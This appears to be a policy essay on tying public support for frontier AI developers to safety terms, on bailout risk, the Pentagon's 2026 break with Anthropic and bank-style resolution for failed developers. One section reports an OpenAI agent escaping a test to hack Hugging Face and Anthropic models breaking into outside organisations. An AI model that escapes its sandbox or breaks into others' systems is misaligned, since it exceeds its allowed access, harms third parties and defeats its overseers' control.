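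The government could provide some of that protection by charging all supported developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Anthropic already accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Ball suggests that certifiers' employees could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, and that people who recently worked in the industry could be barred from certifiers' boards. He would also consider limiting how many of a certifier's staff came from the industry. Strict rules would exclude many experts, since much of the expertise is in the industry. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra recommends, would let other scientists notice when an auditor had been too lenient.

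### Box-ticking and small developers

A developer could satisfy every written term without becoming much safer, like the banks that Duchin and Sosyura studied. Ball would address this by letting several certifiers compete, so that they can try different methods and replace those that fail. That may keep standards up to date, but the developers would be the certifiers' customers, and some would prefer a cheap audit to one that reveals problems.

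Unpredictable checks are probably a better safeguard. A developer can prepare for a questionnaire, but it is harder to prepare for a red team that chooses its own target or an investigator who can ask for any record. Some measures also improve safety even when a developer adopts them only to pass a check. For example, limiting who can copy a model's weights makes theft harder.

Small developers have a different complaint, because much of the cost of an audit does not depend on the size of the company. If an audit and the work it requires cost $20 million, a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04%. If support went only to companies that could afford this, the largest developers would increase their lead. Ball adds that fixed thresholds for frontier models cover more small companies over time, because the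 same capabilities keep getting cheaper.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies by revenue, as New York does. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with billions from investors could train a frontier model before it had sold much. Lawmakers would do better to base the terms on what a company's models can do and how much support it receives, and to pay for the audit if a small company's model is capable enough to need one. Small companies are less of a concern with Special Compute Zones, since few of them need 5 gigawatts of power.

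### Political misuse

The more valuable the support, the more tempted officials will be to use its conditions for other purposes. An administration could fail a developer in a safety review for criticising it, or add demands unrelated to safety. The federal government already buys only language models that it considers free of ideological bias, and it could place a similar condition on permits or legal protection.

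Ball would keep the commission's powers narrow. It could license, investigate and remove certifiers, but it could not make broad rules, and the law would forbid it to consider anything beyond the kinds of harm that the legal protection covers. Some members would serve because of their government posts, and Congress and the president would appoint others. Since private certifiers would assess the developers, an angry official could not fail a developer directly. The official could still pressure a certifier by threatening its licence, which would put the legal protection of all its clients at risk.

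AI Now's automatic clawbacks would leave officials less choice. If every breach triggered repayment under a fixed formula, officials could not use clawbacks to punish a compliant developer for its criticism or excuse a friendly one that broke the rules. But a formula would only suit breaches that a court would recognise, such as a missed reporting deadline or a missing security control. It would not suit a finding that a model may be misaligned, which is a judgment on which people may reasonably disagree. For such findings, a government could use a milder penalty, such as pausing new permits until the developer had answered the evaluators' doubts. It could publish its reasons and allow an appeal, while letting the developer's existing data centres keep running.

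## Would the United States withhold support from a leading AI developer?

Safety terms deter a developer only if it expects to lose something when it breaks them. In the earlier example, the terms worked only if the developer thought it had a more than even chance of losing support once caught. The United States showed that it will cut off a leading developer when it removed Anthropic's models from its military systems in 2026. But it did so after Anthropic insisted on safety limits, and it has announced no loss of support for developers whose AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. It would probably also let one developer go bankrupt if others were healthy enough to take over its work. If several failed together, it would be much more likely to rescue them.

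### Promises of no bailout

In early November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a media event that the company hoped to finance its investments with help from banks, private equity firms and a federal "backstop". She withdrew the remark less than a day later. Jain's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* quotes her as saying that the word had "muddied the point", which was that industry and government both had a part to play. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not need or seek a bailout.

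According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded details of the White House's meetings with AI companies and pointed to a letter of 27 October in which OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees and access to federal tax credits. She suspected that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to bail it out. Leicht thinks critics were too quick to see such requests as bids for a bailout, because reducing the risk of making chips in America would help the whole industry. Both could be right, since a loan guarantee can be sensible industrial policy and still lead lenders to expect a rescue.

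David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, responded to Friar on 6 November. Asianet Newsable's *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks* (2025) quotes his reasoning that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models: "If one fails, others will take its place." This is more believable than a promise alone, because it explains why refusing support would do the country little harm.

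Later that month, Sacks cited a newspaper report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers took this as a hint that the government would step in. The next day Sacks said that this reading puzzled him, that he still opposed a bailout and that he did not think the industry needed one.

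His two statements are compatible. The government can do without any one company, but it fears a slump in the whole industry. A developer could therefore conclude that it is more likely to be rescued if it fails at the same time as its rivals, which is the incentive Acharya and Yorulmazer found among banks.

Leicht argues that the episode hurt OpenAI because the administration's refusal removed "much helpful ambiguity". Central bankers wanted ambiguity to make banks careful, but it had probably made OpenAI less careful by letting lenders hope for a rescue that no official had promised. If investors overestimate the chance of a rescue, a clear refusal should deter them better than silence.

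Members of Congress have also made pledges. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that Congress should not entertain a bailout if the AI bubble popped. Senator Ron Wyden told Quartz that he would not approve one without vigorous oversight "in place ahead of time". That is a form of ex ante conditionality, though it implies that he might support a rescue on the right terms.

On 28 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution against rescuing AI companies, or financial institutions that become insolvent by investing in them. The resolution is nonbinding and would leave existing laws on financial assistance and bankruptcy unchanged (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Failing companies would be expected to reorganise or sell their assets in bankruptcy, and executives who broke the law would face civil or criminal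 penalties. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats control the House, or sooner if possible.

Passing the resolution would not stop a later Congress from changing its mind, as Congress did within days in 2008. The resolution's practical requests could achieve more. Casar and Waters want AI companies to disclose more about their debts and financial ties to lenders, and they want the government to help households and protect retirement savings in a slump. If officials knew who would lose money and could help workers and pensioners directly, they would have less reason to rescue an AI company.

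### Why officials might give way

Rivalry with China is probably the main reason to doubt these pledges. Officials who want American companies to build the most capable AI will hesitate to take permits, contracts or computing power away from one of them. Leicht cites as a precedent the 1971 rescue of the aircraft maker Lockheed, which was too important to the armed forces for the government to let it fail. The IMF has given easier terms to strategically useful borrowers, which suggests that an AI developer of similar importance would also be treated leniently.

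Leicht also sees a weakness in the strategic argument. It depends on the belief that AI will become far more useful, which many people would doubt after a crash bad enough to require a bailout. Voters might ask why such an important technology had failed to earn the revenue its makers predicted.

The armed forces already depend on a few models. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* reported that the Pentagon would need more than a month to start replacing Anthropic's Claude, which American forces were using in operations in Iran. According to Scientific American, one difficulty is that people who have used a model for months know its typical mistakes and may keep checking for those while the replacement makes different ones. The most skilled users lose the most because they have customised their ways of working the most.

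Financial markets depend on a few developers too. By November 2025, OpenAI had signed agreements worth $1.1 trillion with chipmakers and cloud companies, more than twice its valuation at the time. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts over 3,000 data centres planned or under construction in the United States. If a developer collapsed after promising to pay for many of them, its suppliers and their lenders would lose income they expected. Investors might then stop funding the other developers. Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed.

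However, the total exaggerates what a collapse would destroy. As Leicht notes, much of it consists of commitments to pay for unbuilt data centres and undelivered chips. Cancelling these commitments would lower the sellers' share prices but leave the chips and electricity available for other uses.

### Why one developer may be expendable

In the earlier example, a firm's collapse cost the public 500 and a rescue cost 250, of which 100 was immediate. Suppose instead that rivals can take over a failed AI developer's customers, data centres and staff, so its collapse costs the public only 60. Refusing help then costs less than even the immediate part of a rescue, so time inconsistency does not arise.

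Officials would have to decide before they knew whether the rivals could cope. If *r* is the chance that they can, refusing costs on average

60*r* + 500(1 − *r*) = 500 − 440*r*.

| Chance that rivals can take over (*r*) | Average cost of refusing | Government that counts all the costs of a rescue (250) | Government that counts only the immediate cost (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | Rescues | Rescues |
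| 0.75 | 170 | Refuses | Rescues |
| 0.95 | 82 | Refuses | Refuses |

A government that considers the future refuses support once *r*, the probability that rivals can take over, passes about 0.57. A government that thinks only about the next few months, perhaps because an election is near, refuses only once *r* passes about 0.91.

*r* depends heavily on why the developer failed. If its managers spent recklessly or its products fell behind, its rivals will probably be healthy enough to replace it. In an industry-wide slump, *r* would be much lower. So Sacks's claim that one company is replaceable is compatible with Leicht's claim that OpenAI's collapse might cause others to fail.

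The China argument is also weaker against punishing one careless developer than against slowing the whole industry. Suppose the top two American developers are eight and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. Suspending the leader for a year would cut the American lead by two months, while suspending all the American developers would threaten the entire lead.

The United States also has a large advantage in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Comparing two sites does not measure either country's total, and China could spread its computing over many smaller ones. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so a delay in opening one American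 data centre is unlikely to close the gap.

Politicians would face little public anger for being strict with AI developers. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These results are better evidence that voters would oppose a bailout than that they would reward officials for enforcing safety terms, since the campaigns against data centres were largely about electricity bills, water and pollution.

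A government can withhold some of its support without withholding all of it. By the earlier estimate, delaying one finished $10 billion data centre by a year would cost its developer about $800 million, while the country would still have thousands of others in use or under construction. Officials can impose a penalty like that repeatedly without risking a financial crisis. They would find it much harder to threaten a developer with bankruptcy and mean it.

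### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The clearest test so far began as a contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, a few months after signing a $200 million agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

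Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

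Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to agree and threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

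Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, cancelled its contracts with the company. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began removing Claude within days.

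In court, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company suing the government has a reason to estimate high, but the ban on contractors clearly threatened much more of its revenue than losing the $200 million agreement did.

Rivals did take Anthropic's place. On the day of the deadline, Altman said that OpenAI had the same "red lines" as Anthropic (Michigan Public, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026). But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", although OpenAI was a competitor and had just won Anthropic's customer.

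The replacement took a little over seven months, longer than planned. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael thought the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading company could change from month to month. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

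Michael said that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He had a stake in the decision, so his remark is weak evidence about the models' quality. The switch is much stronger evidence that the government can replace a leading developer as a supplier, even one whose model it has been using in a war.

The government found it harder to do without Anthropic's newest technology. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language, saying "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic offered government agencies access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta,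 2026) reports that by June, agencies were asking the White House whether they could use Mythos and getting no clear answer. A developer could conclude that a sufficiently useful new model would soften a penalty.

### What the courts have decided

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked both the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only written justification was a four-page memo.

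On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case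 was still open in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its systems, but Lin's ruling prevents the government from extending the ban to every agency and contractor.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so a government that wanted to enforce safety terms could decline to renew a contract at fairly low legal risk. Judging by both rulings, it would take a much greater risk by punishing a company for what it says or ordering other companies to stop dealing with it. Terms that the government publishes in advance, and enforces with evidence of a breach and a chance for the company to reply, should survive a challenge more easily than penalties announced on social media.

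The dispute is evidence against the assumption that the government would not withdraw support from a leading developer. It should also worry supporters of safety conditions, because the government withdrew support from a company for being more cautious than officials wanted. That gives other developers good reason to fear angering the Pentagon, but little reason to run more safety tests. Dean Ball and the Institute for Progress, who both proposed tying support to safety or security standards, joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

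### What governments did after the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident and the break-ins by Anthropic's models gave governments a chance to penalise developers for poor safety.

| Event in 2026 | American response | Did the developer lose support? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps two limits on military use | Blacklisting, government-wide ban and boycott by contractors | Yes, until a court blocked part of it |
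| An OpenAI agent hacks Hugging Face | Voluntary accord, requests for incident reports and warnings | None announced |
| Anthropic's models break into outside organisations | Voluntary accord, requests for incident reports and warnings | None announced, apart from the earlier dispute |

The Pentagon gave OpenAI more work that year while replacing Claude. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar responded to the incidents with a bill, which has not become law. Common Dreams describes it as an attempt to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control.

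This leniency has some innocent explanations. The break-ins happened during tests, and the companies disclosed them; harsh punishment might have discouraged such disclosure. The government also had no published safety condition for them to break. The episode therefore does not prove that officials would ignore a breach of a written term, but even a serious and embarrassing failure did not lead them to withdraw support on their own initiative.

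The European Union has gone further. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The office sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still considering the companies' answers and could eventually fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times New York's top fine for a first violation.

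The EU may struggle to use this power. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, and that some think its research exemption protects this kind of testing. If they are right, a developer could escape punishment for a dangerous experiment.

The EU may find it easier to be strict with OpenAI and Anthropic because they are American, so it would not be weakening a leading company of its own. But it supplies little of the land, power and military work these companies depend on. It can mainly threaten them with a fine or, in a serious case, restricted access to European customers, and it has not yet used either against them.

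### Do the talks with China change the incentive?

If China restrained its own developers, the United States would lose less by restraining American ones. Suppose that strictly enforcing safety terms prevents 6 units of accident harm on average. Enforcement also loses the United States 10 units of advantage if China does not restrain its developers, but only 2 if it does. If *m* is the chance that China restrains them, the average loss is 10 − 8*m*, so enforcement is worthwhile when *m* exceeds 0.5.

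After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

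US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

These talks have probably not raised *m* by much. American officials would need to know what China had promised and whether Chinese developers were complying, and the public accounts describe neither limits on training nor inspections. Even under a detailed agreement, each government would be tempted to excuse its own leading company rather than punish it.

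The incident channel could still be useful if it gave each side evidence that the other took accidents seriously. The November meeting may also have slightly changed the argument in Washington, because a president who has called for joint guardrails will find it harder to dismiss every safety condition as helping China.

Terms that protect models from theft do not depend on *m*. If Chinese spies copied a leading American model, the United States could lose months of its lead at once, whatever China had promised about safety. An administration that cares mainly about staying ahead has a good reason to enforce security terms, even against its favourite developer. It has a weaker reason to enforce terms on testing or release, because those terms may slow American companies while protecting people in every country.

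## Can the state save a developer's technology without saving its owners?

A government would struggle to let several leading AI developers collapse together, because its armed forces and businesses use their models every day. But it could keep the models running without saving the shareholders. After 2008, bank regulators applied this idea in a procedure called resolution. A public authority takes over a failing firm and keeps its vital functions going while the owners and creditors bear the losses.

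In the earlier example, a collapse cost the public 500 and a rescue 250, of which 100 was immediate. If resolution costs 80, even a government that thinks only about the next few months will prefer it to a rescue.

Officials must also believe that the procedure will work. If *f* is the chance that it goes wrong and causes the full collapse, resolution costs on average

80(1 − *f*) + 500*f* = 80 + 420*f*.

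A government that counts all the costs of a rescue will choose resolution if *f* is below about 0.40. One that counts only the immediate cost will choose it only if *f* is below about 0.05, so it must be at least 95% sure that resolution will work, even though nobody may have tried the procedure on such a large firm.

### How a bank goes through resolution

The G20 countries endorsed an international standard for resolution in 2011. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), from the body that wrote the standard, explains the main steps:

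1. While the bank is still healthy, it and its regulators plan how to value its assets quickly and which functions must continue.
2. When the bank can no longer survive alone, the authority takes control. It can replace the managers and does not need the shareholders' consent.
3. The authority either keeps the existing company or moves the vital functions to a temporary one, leaving the old shares and some of the debts behind.
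4. It wipes out the shareholders and converts debt into new shares, which is called a bail-in. The bank's lenders become its owners.
5. The central bank lends the bank cash until customers trust it again, and the new owners reorganise it.

An invented bank shows how a bail-in works.

| | Before | After losing 15 | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Deposits | 70 | 70 | 70 |
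| Bonds | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Owners' capital | 10 | −5 | 15 |

The old shareholders lose everything. The bondholders swap a claim of 20 for a bank with capital of 15, and the depositors lose nothing. Owners who expect this treatment have as much reason to be careful as owners who expect bankruptcy. The world's largest banks must issue enough suitable bonds in advance for a bail-in to work.

### Credit Suisse had a plan

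Credit Suisse was one of the two largest Swiss banks. In October 2022, after years of scandals and losses, customers were withdrawing up to 15 billion francs a day. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had already begun preparing that summer for the bank's failure. It valued the bank twice, drafted the legal documents and cut the time it needed to carry out a resolution to five days.

A second run on Credit Suisse began on 15 March 2023, shortly after Silicon Valley Bank failed. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA was ready to carry out a plan under which the bank would have reopened on Monday with new managers and high-quality capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times the usual requirement. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning months earlier.

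The Swiss authorities instead arranged a merger between Credit Suisse and its rival UBS. They lent the banks cash and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. An emergency decree stopped shareholders of both banks from voting on the deal.

| Who had money at stake | Under the merger | Under the resolution plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs | Would have lost everything |
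| Holders of AT1 bonds | Lost about 16 billion francs at face value | Would have lost everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Kept their claims | Would have swapped over 50 billion francs of debt for shares |

AT1 bonds are risky debt that a bank can write off in a crisis. Their holders normally rank ahead of shareholders, yet they lost everything while the shareholders kept something. The holders of bail-in bonds, which exist to absorb losses, did even better. Lenders to other large banks could conclude that the authorities would hesitate to impose losses on them too.

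### Why the authorities chose a merger

FINMA (2023) said that the takeover was the fastest way to calm the situation and carried less risk. According to the Financial Stability Board, the authorities feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders would spread the panic. They also doubted that customers would trust an independent Credit Suisse, however much capital it had. American law treats swapping bonds for shares as a sale of securities, so the bank needed to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption. Officials at the American securities regulator thought the necessary disclosures would be difficult to prepare over a weekend.

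These worries were reasonable, but the merger also had problems, and it needed emergency laws and large public loans. Representatives of 13 large investors later told the Financial Stability Board's reviewers that market participants had expected a resolution and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to the bank. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability reported that most of its interviewees thought a bail-in was considerably less likely to cause a global crisis than the central bank and finance ministry had suggested.

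The officials thought *f* in the earlier formula was too high. They could not test their estimate without risking the crisis they feared, and they had a willing buyer.

The official reviews were mostly favorable to the authorities. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) credited them with preventing a global financial crisis and did not find that official misconduct had caused the bank's failure. But it wanted the rules to take more account of a large bank's foreign business, and it noted that this was the second time the state had needed to save an important bank (quoted in Niepelt). The Swiss government, the Federal Council, welcomed the committee's finding that the takeover was better than the alternatives.

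The Financial Stability Board concluded from the episode that the resolution framework was sound, because the Swiss authorities had an alternative they could have carried out. That reading is generous, and the Board wrote the standard it was assessing. The episode is evidence that officials can prepare a resolution for a giant bank, but not that the resolution would work.

The public lost no money on the guarantee, which UBS gave up in August 2023. But the merger left Switzerland with a single giant bank. finews' *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power* reports the expert group's warning that no other large Swiss bank could take over UBS. By arranging the merger, the authorities avoided an untested procedure but made it more likely that they will need one in a future crisis.

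### What an AI developer would need to keep running

No American agency has similar powers over AI developers, so a failing developer would normally go through bankruptcy. Bankruptcy would affect each part of its work differently.

| What may need to continue | What ordinary bankruptcy could do | What a plan could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Control of model weights | Lead to a sale to the highest bidder | Secure storage and a list of acceptable buyers |
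| Security | Put its budget at risk from cost cuts | Money that managers cannot spend on anything else |
| Key staff | Leave them with worthless shares and offers from rivals | Bonuses for staying, agreed and funded in advance |
| Compute contracts | Let the developer cancel them, but make it pay for what it still uses | Terms that let a temporary company take them over |
| Critical customers | Give them no special right to continued service | A list of essential users and tested replacements |

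Model weights create the hardest problem. In bankruptcy, managers must try to get a good price for the company's assets, and the best offer might come from a buyer with poor security. The government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it has less power over a careless American one. A model, unlike a factory, can also be copied, and people may forget to delete some of the copies.

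Buyers may want more than the models. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article on AI bankruptcies by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that a failed company's internal messages, code records and human feedback can be valuable training material. At a frontier developer, such records might also describe security weaknesses or ways around a model's safeguards. A resolution authority would need to decide which assets to withhold from sale.

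Staff could leave before the authority had finished reviewing the developer's contracts. After the American bank failures of 2023, the Financial Stability Board found that plans for keeping key staff were critically important and that weak preparation could hinder a resolution. Employees of AI developers often hold shares, so wiping out the owners would also reduce the wealth of the staff the authority most needed to keep. Paying 200 essential employees $2 million each to stay for a year would cost $400 million. American bankruptcy law tightly restricts retention bonuses for a company's senior insiders.

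The Pentagon took just over seven months to replace Claude, which suggests how long a temporary company might have to serve its most dependent customers. Suppose a failed developer earns $2 billion a month and spends $3 billion, half on serving customers and security and half on training new models. Continuing everything for eight months would cost the state $8 billion. If the authority stopped the training, and revenue fell to $1.2 billion a month because some customers left, the state would pay $2.4 billion over the same period.

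A bail-in would help an AI developer less than it helps a bank. It removes debt and interest payments but brings in no cash, and a developer that has raised money mostly by selling shares may have few bonds to convert. A government could instead require developers to set aside several months' running costs in an account that only the authority could draw on.

After an accident, the victims would also be creditors. If a bail-in treated their claims like bonds, it would pay them in shares of the company that had harmed them. The law would need to put victims ahead of lenders and let them claim against the temporary company as well as the old one. People injured in GM's cars generally could not claim against both the old company and the new one.

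### Bankruptcy without a rescue

The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* recommends that the government let failing AI companies fail. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that ordinary bankruptcy suits these companies better than banks. Bankruptcy stops creditors from collecting while a company reorganises. At a bank, that would lock up customers' deposits for months or years, but AI companies have no depositors. Under the proposal, government help would go to workers, pensioners and electricity customers harmed by the crash.

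This is a good answer for a single developer with healthy rivals, and it does not depend on the institute's doubtful view that AI has little strategic importance. The institute also notes that AI chips last less than a decade and quickly lose value as better ones appear. If $20 billion of chips lost 30% of their value in a year, a year-long case would cost creditors $6 billion.

The institute would not let the largest technology companies buy OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies cheaply after a crash. That would prevent a few companies from owning even more of the industry, but it would also exclude the buyers most able to keep a failed developer's models running. A government that had banned those buyers would have more reason to step in itself.

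For failing financial institutions, the institute mentions speed bankruptcy, which is close to a bail-in and immediately transfers ownership from shareholders to creditors. It would suit AI developers too, because it would avoid a long dispute over who controlled the company. But creditors who had never wanted to run a frontier laboratory might care mainly about selling it, so someone would still have to protect the model weights.

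### Turning failed developers into national laboratories

In August 2026, Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders proposed that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). The companies' research would continue in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and their computing would become a regulated public service, like water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

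The proposal rules out golden parachutes for executives and investors, and would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels. The pay cut would save money but drive away staff when the laboratory most needed them. The government could limit the departures by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as it does at most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, whose employees are not civil servants.

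The effect of a government purchase on moral hazard depends on the price. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. If a developer would be worth $5 billion in bankruptcy and the government paid $50 billion for it, the purchase would amount to a $45 billion rescue of the owners. The government could pay less by waiting until the shares were nearly worthless, but investors who expected a purchase might keep the shares from falling that far. Schneier and Sanders do not say what lenders would receive. If the government repaid lenders in full, it would encourage them to finance the next developer just as freely.

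A more basic objection is that nationalisation removes the owners but may continue the dangerous activity. A bank authority keeps payments and deposits going because customers depend on them. Customers may also depend on an AI developer's existing models, but none yet depends on the more capable model it is training. A takeover that protects "the technology" as a whole would preserve the new model along with the existing ones.

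Public control could reduce or increase the danger. Schneier and Sanders want the laboratories to focus on useful products instead of trying to replace human intelligence, and to stop competing over ever larger training runs. That would remove some commercial pressure to cut corners. But a later government could change those aims, and rivalry with China would remain. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have removed the two limits on military use that the company refused to drop. Some commenters on Schneier's blog raised a similar objection, saying they did not trust the government with such power.

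Nationalisation may also fail to deter the people who build AI. A founder who cares more about creating a powerful model than getting rich will not much fear losing shares if the state promises to finish the project.

A resolution law could reduce these problems by separating service from development. When the authority took over, it would stop training more capable models. It would keep existing models available to essential users unless the models were unsafe. Restarting training would require approval from a separate safety regulator, so the officials running the laboratory could not approve their own work. The authority would also have to sell or close the company by a fixed date. The pause would be hardest to maintain if developers in other countries kept going, but officials would at least have to defend a decision to restart.

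### How an emergency can undo a commitment

A resolution plan works only if officials use it. Governments have tried to bind themselves in several ways, and each leaves some way out.

| Commitment | How it is meant to work | How officials could undo it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Bans rescues or limits who can approve them | Repeal it, use an exception or issue an emergency decree |
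| Independent agency | Gives the decision to officials who do not face elections | Replace its leaders or arrange a rescue elsewhere |
| Automatic trigger | Imposes losses when a number crosses a line | Change the number, redefine it or delay measuring it |
| Graduated penalties | Start with losses small enough to impose | Waive one step at a time |

Often nobody can go to court to enforce a statute against rescues. Someone who loses money because the state refuses help has a reason to sue, but a rescue mostly harms taxpayers, and American courts seldom let people sue merely as taxpayers. Congress could give a rescued developer's competitors a clear right to challenge the help. Even then, judges would be reluctant to stop a rescue during a panic, and a ruling two years later could not undo investors' expectation of future rescues.

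An independent agency is less likely to rescue a company as a favor to an owner who supports the president. But independence does not remove the fear of a collapse. FINMA had the legal documents for a resolution and still preferred the merger. Ministers can also decide before the agency does, as Ball believes Paulson did with Lehman Brothers. It would help if the agency published its resolution plans and had to explain publicly why it had not used one.

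The AT1 bonds show how an automatic trigger can fail. Their contracts allowed a write-off after a defined event, and FINMA thought the government's support for Credit Suisse met the definition. About 3,000 investors appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) reports that the court disagreed with FINMA, because the bank still had enough capital and the support only provided cash. On the day of the write-off, the government had amended its emergency decree to give FINMA the power to order it, but the court found the amendment unconstitutional.

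FINMA (2025) said it would take the case to the Federal Supreme Court, and Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) described it as still pending in late October 2026. The government has done better in other cases at that court, including a ruling that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, which Feller and Frey analyse in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026). But more than three years after the write-off, investors still do not know whether it will stand.

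The trigger for an AI developer could be simpler. The law might require the authority to take over when the company has less than 60 days' cash, excluding money that lenders have only promised. A court could check that figure. This trigger would cover a developer running out of money, but not a rich one whose model had become dangerous, because no comparable number exists for that danger. Officials could still avoid a takeover by giving the company a short-term loan just before its cash fell below the limit, so the law would also need to exclude public loans from the count.

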